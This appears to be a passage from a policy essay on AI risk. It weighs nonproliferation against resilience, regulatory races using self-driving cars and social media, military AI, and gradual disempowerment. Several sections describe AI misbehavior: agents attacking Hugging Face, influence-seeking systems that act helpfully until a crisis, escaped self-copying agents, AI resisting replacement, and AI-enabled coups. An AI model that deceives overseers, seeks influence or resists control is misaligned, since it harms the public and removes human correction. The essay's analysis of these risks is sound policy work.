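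The participants were also beginners, and an expert or a government laboratory might benefit from AI in other ways, such as solving a design problem rather than learning to handle equipment. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial using 2026 models. The result casts doubt on confident claims that AI has already made novices dangerous, but further testing is still warranted.

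Screening DNA orders is a promising defence because biological weapons, unlike AI models, have a physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on the spread of nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable for the same reason, since those weapons depend on enriched uranium. Screening is in effect nonproliferation applied to materials, and as with other nonproliferation efforts, a few suppliers who don't take part can undo much of the work of the others. If screening is patchy, the difficulty of getting information and advice matters more again, and so do safeguards on AI models.

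### Extraordinary measures and ordinary ones

Thompson never said exactly which restrictions he wanted, so Kapoor and Narayanan supplied a definition of "extraordinary" intervention. It has three marks, and a measure needs stronger justification the more of them it has:

- It restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, rather than harm that has happened or that somebody has demonstrated.
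- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal could misuse.
- It bypasses normal democratic procedure, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

By this standard, asking companies to submit models voluntarily for testing before release is a mild measure. Requiring a licence for every new model would be much more extraordinary, especially if a president imposed it by decree. OpenAI's limits on Astra lack the third mark and show little of the second, since the company restricted its own product. A measure can therefore slow the spread of a capability without being extraordinary, although the public then depends on the judgement of a company that earns money from the model.

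A standard that requires evidence of harm is difficult to apply to very large harms. Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject precaution altogether, but they want a stronger justification for it. A government can reasonably wait for cases of ordinary fraud before responding. But the first engineered epidemic might itself be the catastrophe, so the government has to rely partly on evidence about capabilities.

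One argument for resilience over nonproliferation is that nonproliferation can fail suddenly. If society's main defence is that only a few companies have powerful models, a theft, a leak or a cheaper training method could remove it, and the organisations that relied on it will have prepared least. Defences spread across email systems, hospitals and DNA suppliers don't all fail at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products depend on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

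Nonproliferation also concentrates power. If governments decide which models people may publish, they gain lasting influence over research and speech, and the companies allowed to publish face less competition. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the restrictions to become stricter as training gets cheaper, because more people will be able to build a dangerous model. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. After the courts and later governments reversed most of those restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

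The opposing case begins with the difficulty of correcting mistakes with open models. AISI explains that a company that discovers a serious problem with a closed model can add safeguards, block users or withdraw the model, but it permanently loses those options once people have downloaded an open one. A government that mistakenly delays a harmless model can lift the restriction after the public has lost some months of benefit, while no later decision can undo the release of a dangerous open model. This asymmetry justifies some caution even when the danger is uncertain. It was largely absent with encryption, which was mainly a means of protection.

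Resilience is also hard to achieve in practice because it requires legislatures, agencies, companies and local institutions to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think the US federal government is bad at this. They call its record on resilience "underwhelming" and say that even measures both sides support, such as transparency rules, have not led to concrete federal action. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is good advice, but a government choosing between policies this year has to work with the institutions it has. If *R* is going to stay long, lengthening *L* becomes more valuable.

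### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if nonproliferation can provide only a few months' delay, the urgent priority should be resilience. They are right about the priority, but the delay is still valuable because organisations can use it to build resilience. They themselves say that testing before release could give defenders more time.

The value of the extra months depends on who uses them. Suppose a delay of three months extends *L* from six months to nine. An electricity company that needs eight months to repair its systems would no longer be exposed for two months. A hospital that needs three years would be exposed for 27 months instead of 30, which hardly justifies a restriction on everyone else. A delay therefore helps most when many important organisations are close to ready, or when a few widely used programs need repair and their makers can finish in time,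 and it helps very little if nobody is preparing.

The harm from a delay depends just as much on its form. If a company gives its newest model to defenders a short time before the public, other users lose little. Early access would be more useful if it included hospitals and power companies, or the firms that maintain their systems, as well as the technology companies that already have the best security staff. A permanent ban on open models would do much more harm. It would take away models that people can run privately and cheaply, and prevent some safety research that requires access to a model's parameters. It would also be hard to enforce, since several of the leading open models come from China.

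For cyberattacks, this favours short delays with a definite purpose over a general policy of nonproliferation. Biological weapons warrant more caution because the possible harm is greater and cannot be fixed with a patch. A three-month delay may achieve little, however, because governments need longer than that to build a complete screening system. If tests found that a model gave real help with biological weapons, it would be reasonable to withhold that ability from open release until screening improved, even if developers could freely release its other abilities.

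### Measuring the balance

A policy of this kind needs safety research even if AI is a normal technology, because somebody has to find out which models are dangerous enough to delay. Most current tests measure only the attacker's side. AISI's tests in Zero Energy included no defenders and did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to strengthen the range and to test models from both outside and inside the network. A direct test of the offence-defence balance would also give a defending team a model of equal ability, then compare how long the attackers take to break in with how long the defenders take to find and repair the same weaknesses.

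In biology, the most useful experiment would repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models, many more participants and some trained biologists. It could use harmless tasks that require similar skills. The result would matter to both sides, since Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on practical barriers that newer models might help people overcome.

Research on safeguards is most valuable where downstream defences are weak. Researchers could look for safeguards that still work after someone modifies an open model, or for ways to detect an attack that a customer has split between several accounts. If neither proves possible, governments will have better grounds for deciding which models should stay closed.

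Defensive tools deserve at least as much money, especially those that can install and check fixes in organisations with few security staff. AI can already find flaws faster than many hospitals can fix them, so a better bug-finder would only add to their list of unfixed flaws. A tool that updated old systems without interrupting patient care would shorten *R* for the organisations that Kapoor and Narayanan say are most at risk.

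## Self-driving cars, social media and competition that cuts safety

Testing before release, early access for defenders and better safeguards all take an AI company's time or money. A rival that skips them can reach customers first, so even a company that wants to be careful may decide it has to skip them too. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an arms race, in which riskier competitors drive out safer ones.

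In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such races are very common. Their American examples include garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation. They argue that regulation can end these races, and can do the same for AI if regulators work industry by industry. If they are right, competition makes good regulators important but is only a weak reason to expect a catastrophe. They compare self-driving cars and social media, two industries that already use AI and turned out very differently.

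### Why a careful company can lose

Companies cut safety when somebody else pays for the accidents. Suppose a precaution costs a company $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of harm. Society gains if the company adopts it. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make the company pay for only a tenth of that harm, the precaution costs it $10 million and saves it only $5 million. The company could still profit from the precaution if customers paid more for a safer product, but customers usually can't judge how safe a product is.

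Rules end the race by making every company pay for more of the harm it causes, so a careful company no longer loses business to a careless one. In this example, the precaution saves the company money once it has to pay for more than a fifth of the harm. Regulators can set standards and inspect how companies work, make them liable for the results, or require labels and certificates that show buyers which products are safe.

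### Four self-driving companies

Narayanan and Kapoor compared four companies with different attitudes to safety. Alphabet's Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and lost its licence. When the essay was written, it was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers to test unfinished software, faced lawsuits and investigations. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped determine how well each company did, and that the constant threat of losing a licence kept companies in check.

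Waymo was still well ahead in late 2026. It was operating in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, the company's busiest month there. An analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

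Even so, on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in other states but kept operating on ordinary streets.

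This is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation should work. The DMV acted without waiting for someone to be hurt, the cars were clearly Waymo's, and Waymo lost part of its service. The DMV could also match the penalty to the fault, because rules it adopted in April allow targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A regulator that could only shut down the whole service might have hesitated.

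Tesla's record fits the argument less well. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. The next day, federal regulators began an audit of whether Tesla had been right to certify that the car met federal standards (ABC News, *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles with no brakes*, 2026). American carmakers certify their own vehicles (Abraham, *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*, 2026), and an audit does not mean that the regulators have found a fault.

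In October the same regulators were considering a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits near schools. They estimated that the complaint covered about 1,000 vehicles, but independent counts up to June had found only a few dozen in service, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026). The estimate may include cars that Tesla doesn't use every day, but the company has evidently kept expanding while under investigation. Tesla's approach to safety may still prove expensive, but it had not forced the company out of the market by late 2026.

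Four companies are also too few to show that safety leads to success. Alphabet's wealth allowed Waymo to expand slowly, so money could explain both its good safety record and its lead. Cruise is better evidence, because losing its licence directly limited its operations.

### Why social media went differently

The recommendation algorithms that choose what people see on social media are also a kind of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that companies arguably paid too little attention to safety when designing them, and that TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations. Regulators were slow to respond.

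One reason is that it is hard to establish who caused the harm, and a company will rarely have to pay if nobody can show it was responsible. People can see which company's driverless car hit a cyclist, but when a teenager becomes depressed after using several apps for years, nobody can say how much each app contributed. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, researchers still disagreed about the harm these algorithms do.

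Transport also had a head start of more than a century. In the early decades of the car, people did not think manufacturers were responsible for safety. California could restrict Waymo quickly because it already had a licensing system, trained officials and a public that expected cars to be safe.

This history makes the comparison with cars less reassuring. Thompson counts an early period of "safety chaos", before regulation catches up, as normal for a new technology. If AI starts improving itself as soon as the AI Futures Project expects, it could become extremely capable while its regulation is still as undeveloped as that of early cars.

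Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They therefore want governments to gather evidence early and researchers to identify ethical problems before a product is widespread. That will help only with problems people can foresee, and they say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have had unpredictable effects on society.

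### Which industry AI companies resemble

The comparison suggests three tests for the companies that build the most advanced models: whether people can trace harm to a company, whether the company bears the consequences, and whether a regulator can stop it.

| | Self-driving cars | Social media | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people trace harm to a company? | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes, often only with the company's help |
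| Does the company bear the cost? | Much of it | Little of it | Some of it |
| Can a regulator stop it? | Yes, including on particular roads | Regulators have been slow | The EU can act once a model is on its market |

AI companies fall between self-driving car companies and social media companies in how easily harm can be traced to them. The attack on Hugging Face was a distinct event with an identifiable victim, like a car crash, but the public learned who was responsible when OpenAI said its models had done it. If the company had kept poor records or stayed silent, outsiders might have taken much longer to find out. Fraud committed with a downloaded model is harder to trace, and slow effects on trust or employment will probably be as disputed as the effects of social media.

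AI companies suffer some of the harm from poor safety. OpenAI, for example, lost time when it paused training and shelved a release. But a company that pauses on its own falls behind its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of the added safety. Anthropic, for instance, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

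This looks very much like the race that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Anthropic's change can be defended by arguing that if only careful companies pause, careless ones will take the lead. That may well be true, but it is also the usual argument for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, so competition has not ruled out every delay. But Anthropic chose how long to wait, whereas Waymo can't decide for itself when to return to California's freeways.

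Regulators' power to stop an AI company varies greatly by place. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. It could still help establish what a responsible company is expected to do, but it does little to stop a company that expects to profit from breaking the accord.

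Illinois has gone further by passing a law on audits. Before anyone is hurt, auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, and their records can make it easier to trace responsibility if someone is hurt later. Whether audits also change a company's incentives depends on what happens when it fails one. An auditor who can only write a critical report has much less influence than an official who can withdraw a licence.

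The European Union comes closest to having the powers of California's DMV. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can fine a company up to three percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This could make unsafe practices expensive for any company that wants European customers. But withdrawing a model from the market doesn't stop its developer from using it internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

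That gap is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to regulate AI industry by industry. Health regulators can oversee a diagnostic tool, and transport regulators can oversee a robotaxi, but a laboratory trains a general-purpose model before anyone applies it in a particular industry. Narayanan and Kapoor also worried less about races to develop AI than about races to deploy it, a ranking that is hard to defend after the incidents of 2026.

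Regulation also depends on governments being willing to impose costs on powerful companies. Paul Ohm, the law professor who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell, wanted them to say more about how AI strengthens companies that already have too much power. If AI companies gain enough influence to weaken the rules, regulation, the usual remedy for a race to cut safety, will fail even if AI is otherwise a normal technology.

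### Learning from accidents

Many safety rules are responses to accidents. The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers. But this method works only if society survives the first accident in good enough shape to learn from it. The lesson will come too late if the first serious AI accident kills millions of people or leaves an AI system beyond human control.

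Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most accidents are local and limited. A faulty medical tool harms patients at the hospitals that use it, and a country that regulates AI badly will mainly hurt its own people. Small failures therefore give companies and governments a reason to improve before a large one happens. This is a good reply for most uses of AI, and it explains why a long list of AI accidents is not in itself evidence of existential risk.

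Waymo's experience shows that fixing a safety problem can take several attempts even in favourable conditions. Its cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, and it suspended freeway rides, recalled its fleet and updated the software. When freeway rides resumed, the cars entered construction zones again. Federal regulators are also investigating whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Society could tolerate these failed fixes because each incident was small, but after a catastrophe there may be no chance to try again.

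Small accidents are useful warnings only if they have the same causes as large ones. A car that enters an empty construction zone has the same fault as one that enters a zone full of workers, so regulators can learn from the harmless case. A system that behaves well until it has enough power to do serious damage would give no such warning.

IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that errors in an AI system's code are hard to correct because they stay hidden, and that developers have to find them mainly through real-world testing. Nobody can responsibly test for a catastrophe that way, so researchers have to produce the warning signs in safe conditions, for example by training a small model to deceive its developers and checking whether their monitoring detects the deception. Society needs this kind of research more when it can learn less from real accidents.

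Narayanan and Kapoor admit exceptions to their optimism about accidents. A company might be so large that its failure does enormous damage before it goes out of business, for example if one AI agent controlled almost all consumer devices and destroyed the data on them. They also mention an agent that escapes from a less prominent company and copies itself, which they treat as a misalignment problem.

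In such cases, even a perfect liability law would leave too little incentive for safety. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a one in 1,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would save money by skipping a $2 billion precaution that removed the risk. For harms this large, governments have to require the precaution in advance.

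Narayanan and Kapoor would address the danger from a very large company by preventing any company from becoming so dominant. That would limit the damage from a failure that affects only a company's own customers. It would help less with an escaped agent, because a smaller company might cause just as much harm and be able to pay for even less of it.

### What the exclusion of military AI leaves open

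Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about competition between countries depends heavily on leaving military AI out of their essay. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which provoked a public backlash rather than an arms race because people feared accidents close to home. That backlash held nuclear power back in many countries. Nuclear weapons did lead to an arms race, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is a cause for concern.

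Military AI does badly on all three tests. Armed forces can keep their failures secret, much of the harm may fall on people in other countries, and no regulator can take away a state's licence. A government can restrain its own forces, and states can sign treaties, but a government that expects its rival to cheat has a strong reason to deploy AI before it is safe.

Some possible routes to an existential catastrophe fall within this excluded area, including two that don't require superintelligence. A government might rely on AI to warn of a nuclear attack, and a false alarm could start a war. It might also give AI agents broad freedom to attack an enemy's computer networks because human approval would be too slow.

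Someone who accepts everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about civilian AI should therefore lower only part of their estimate of existential risk. Suppose a person puts the risk at six percent, with four points from civilian AI and two from military AI. If the essay persuades them to cut the civilian part to one point, the total falls to three percent, and two of those three points come from military AI, which the essay doesn't discuss.

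Military and civilian AI are also hard to keep separate. The US Defense Department has contracts with several of the companies that develop the leading civilian models, and a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's software. If governments see a lead in civilian AI as a military advantage, they may be reluctant to slow their own companies for safety reasons.

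Narayanan and Kapoor consider a similar possibility, that governments in a great-power conflict might accept more accidents at home so that their own AI industry wins. In 2025 they saw no sign of this in how countries were adopting AI, although they noted that talk of a race between the United States and China focused strongly on developing models. They want the safety community to keep pressing policymakers so that careless adoption does not begin, and they call for international cooperation. Such cooperation also needs technical research, because rival governments are unlikely to keep to limits on AI unless each can check what the other is doing without exposing its own secrets.

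## Gradual disempowerment and other slow routes to catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that might never include an event as obviously bad as a break-in, an epidemic or a war started by a false alarm. In this scenario, AI improves in small steps, firms and governments adopt it because it is useful, and people slowly lose influence over their societies, even if no AI system deceives anyone or tries to seize power.

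Gradual disempowerment is a hard case for the normal-technology view because the scenario is compatible with slow change. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will take decades to spread, assume that every AI system does what its owner asks, and still expect the process to end in catastrophe.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It is also because these systems depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives those who run them a reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is hard to notice because no society has ever been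 without it.

In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of the economy, and consumer spending about 70 percent. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyers have earned money too. If AI does all these jobs better and more cheaply, most people lose their main source of income, and firms have less reason to make what those people want.

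Earlier machines usually took over a narrow task, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. AI might compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the tasks that displaced workers would move to. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between firms to speed up the replacement of workers. A firm that has people choose its investments and suppliers may lose to one whose AI decides faster. Employers also pay taxes and social contributions for their staff but not for software. People may stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, which would make the replacement come sooner.

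States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and kept order with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would need its citizens much less.

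The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but the result isn't inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are strong before the money arrives may survive it.

In discussing culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to living things that survive by spreading. Some ideas help the people who hold them, while others spread at their hosts' expense, as parasites do. In the past, an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems come to create, select and pass on most of a culture, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human believers.

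They see an early, fairly harmless example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

### How the losses reinforce each other

An objection is that if one of these systems fails, people can use the others to correct it. For example, voters could make the government regulate companies that stop serving the public. But one system can also influence the others in harmful ways, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

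A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government taxes AI companies to give every citizen an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would gain influence over what they read.

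Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In *relative* disempowerment, people live comfortably and may even get richer, but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The argument is more convincing for the milder outcome, because the extreme one requires governments to let citizens go without food or housing when a small part of a very rich economy's output would provide both.

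### Slow decline with a sudden end

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission does almost no harm by itself.

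Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made sensible public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Society could survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to handle. A long power cut, for instance, is much more dangerous if people no longer believe official instructions.

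Kasirzadeh describes a society that breaks down, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes one that may run extremely well without needing people. The first would probably give warning through more and more crises, but the second might report record growth and falling crime. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience directly addresses the first path but would do less about the second, because an economy can recover quickly from shocks without serving its citizens.

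*What failure looks like* (2019), by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow decline that might end in sudden catastrophe. He argues that goals that are easy to measure can differ from the ones people care about. For example, police can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. AI that learns by trial and error would become very good at improving such numbers by whatever method works. For a while, people would notice and choose better measures, but Christiano thinks the system would eventually become too complex for them to correct.

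The sudden catastrophe in Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training rewards good performance, and a system that sought influence would perform well to get it, so developers might select such systems by accident. These systems would behave helpfully until a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack left society too weak to recover if many automated systems failed together.

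Christiano also gives a reason why early warnings might not persuade anyone to act. If people deal with small failures successfully, they may never see a medium-sized one that would justify expensive precautions. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis, which relies on dangerous behaviour first appearing in a mild form, because people might fix each mild case without addressing the cause.

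Christiano's scenarios describe what happens if alignment fails, but Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could lose their influence even if each AI system works as intended.

### Whether everyone loses power or only most people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, disputes that claim. It argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding extreme power.

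The economic objection is that humans as a group would still have income if wages disappeared, because by default they own the machines and receive the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. Since only a small fraction of people own much capital, most people could still lose their economic influence, but humanity as a whole would keep its influence.

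The notes raise a similar doubt about politics. A few dozen people lead the most powerful countries and AI companies. Aligned AI can warn them that they are about to lose control, and they are few enough to negotiate a way out. The notes estimate that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* also thought concentrated power was more likely than complete disempowerment.

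One answer is that ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. People whose AI systems manage all their property might end up in a similar position. But English kings lost their power partly through a civil war and a revolution, so the comparison also suggests that powerful people resist losing power.

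Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. If the state stops protecting property, workers who lose their savings can still earn wages, but people who live entirely on investments have no other income.

Giving everyone an AI system that faithfully represents them may not be enough either. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the researchers behind the disempowerment paper replied that such representatives might still fail to solve important collective action problems. For example, each company's shareholders may gain from replacing its staff, even if all shareholders would be better off if no company did. A faithful representative would tell each shareholder to vote for replacement unless it could arrange a binding agreement with the others.

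The critics are probably right that a few people are more likely to gain power than everyone is to lose it, but this would still pose an existential risk. If a small group gained permanent control and nobody else could ever influence the future, humanity would suffer a drastic and lasting loss.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two ways AI could concentrate power. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group could seize control by using AI to replace some of the many soldiers and officials who must obey in an ordinary coup. Power could also become concentrated without anyone planning it, as income moves from workers to owners and governments pay less attention to people whose work they no longer need. The notes treat coups as more worrying because they would concentrate power further. Coups also leave less time to respond, so slow adoption by ordinary firms offers little protection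 against them.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Does it need misaligned AI? | Who loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Economies, states and cultures stop needing people | No, according to Kulveit and colleagues | Everyone |
| Accumulative risk | Smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down | No | Everyone, through collapse |
| Measurable goals (Christiano) | AI improves the numbers instead of what people care about | Yes | Everyone |
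| Influence-seeking AI (Christiano) | Many automated systems turn against people during a crisis | Yes | Everyone |
| AI-enabled coup | A small group uses AI to seize control | No | Everyone outside the group |
| Unplanned concentration of power | Income and influence move to the owners of capital | No | Most people who live by working |

### Narayanan and Kapoor's answer

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, systemic harms such as inequality and concentrated power are a greater concern than catastrophic risks. They note that this roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction between accumulative and decisive existential risks, but that her account relies to a large extent on attackers such as hackers, while they are concerned about the present course of capitalism. They consider the resulting harms "extremely serious" but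 unlikely to be existential.

The disagreement may partly be about definitions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that philosophers also count permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes, but they propose using the term mainly for extinction. A comfortable society whose citizens have no say in its future has not suffered an existential catastrophe by this narrower definition, though it may well have by the wider one.

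Narayanan and Kapoor say little directly about why systemic harms would stop short of existential ones. Their best support for that claim is their prediction about work. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs were manual labour. As machines took over that labour, people moved to operating and monitoring them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause a similar change, with a growing share of human work being to control AI systems and specify exactly what they should do.

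Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy's description of truck drivers, who, besides driving, inspect the truck, secure the load, keep food at the right temperature, make repairs and deal with paperwork. Many of these tasks will be harder for AI than driving on a highway. Narayanan and Kapoor add that automating a task usually makes its product cheap, so people turn to whatever machines can't yet do, including tasks that don't exist today. Even if AI eventually did everything people do now, human work might still be valuable.

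If that is right, the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* fails at its first step. Firms and governments would still need large numbers of people, who could strike, refuse orders and demand a share of the wealth.

The prediction that work becomes AI control is plausible while AI makes frequent mistakes. It is less certain in the long run, because people can move to new tasks only if they learn them before AI does. People's bargaining power also depends on how many of them are needed. Modern factories still need people to supervise the machines, but often far fewer than did the work by hand. If a few thousand engineers controlled most of the world's AI systems, that would fit the prediction, but the rest of the population would still have lost its bargaining power.

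### Whether markets will keep people in control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to preserve human control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They recognise that firms will always be tempted to let AI do whole jobs without human involvement, but they think the risk of accidents will hold firms back and that regulation should help.

This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose an AI system approves insurance claims, a wrong decision costs the company $10,000, and a human reviewer who catches every mistake costs $20 a claim. If the system is wrong once in 100 claims, review saves an average of $100 a claim, so the company keeps its reviewers. If the system is wrong once in 10,000 claims, review saves an average of only $1 a claim and still costs $20, so the company will dismiss the reviewers. Any competitor that keeps them will have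 higher costs.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that a system that needs human approval for every decision can lose out to a less safe one. They hope that cheaper kinds of control, such as audits and automatic monitoring, will replace this constant approval. These may prevent errors just as well, but they need fewer people. Companies would therefore have well-controlled AI without depending on a large workforce, and Kulveit and colleagues think that dependence protects people.

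Markets will probably preserve human control longest where a single error is extremely expensive. If a mistake in a chemical plant could cost $1 billion, the owner has good reason to pay for human supervision even when mistakes are very rare. Reliability was also improving slowly in Narayanan's tests, so supervision may remain profitable in many jobs for years.

But control over an AI system mainly benefits whoever has it. A landlord could use a perfectly controlled system to find the highest rent each tenant can pay, and a government could use one to identify its critics. Neither use involves an error, so the business incentive to avoid errors gives neither of them a reason to stop. Narayanan seems to accept the wider point, since he looks to politics rather than alignment to prevent a future in which AI systems own companies.

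### Whether institutions can correct a drift that changes them

Slow change leaves time for a political response. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that once the problem begins, people will understand it much better, have powerful AI to help them, and have a very strong incentive to act if everyone is losing power. It suggests leaving most work on the problem until then and concentrating now on coups and hostile AI, which could leave no time to respond.

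The Industrial Revolution partly supports this optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as their example of severe social disruption, with harsh working conditions and great inequality, and societies eventually corrected many of its worst effects. But factory owners needed workers, and a strike could stop production. Workers whose employers could quickly replace them with AI would have much less bargaining power, so the same kind of correction might not work again.

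Christiano warned in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that delegating work to AI may become irreversible. If society had handed its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, people would have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to replace them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh's scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out human resistance. He says they describe feedback that makes each problem worse but none that holds it back, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He finds this implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. Many also respond to what they expect to happen, as when customers who believe a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money.

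The criticism is useful but somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues explain why attempts to resist might backfire, and Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries. Jedlička is right that neither account gives much attention to who would resist or how they might win. But his alternative isn't entirely reassuring, because he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", and that the most serious disruptions may come from this social reaction as well as from AI itself. A bank run is another case where people's reaction to a danger can cause the harm they feared.

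A simple model shows why the timing of resistance matters. Suppose people's influence stands at 100 points. Each year, the spread of AI removes two points, and people use their influence to win back two percent of what they have. At 100 points, the loss and the recovery balance. If a crisis then cuts their influence to 90, they win back only 1.8 points the next year, and their influence starts to decline. Falling from 90 points to 80 takes about 35 years, but falling from 50 to 40 takes only nine.

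In this invented example, people have the most power to reverse the decline early on, when they have the least reason to notice it. If they resist harder as they become alarmed, as Jedlička would expect, they could win back more than two percent and recover. The outcome depends on whether their effort grows faster than their influence shrinks.

### A small risk every year

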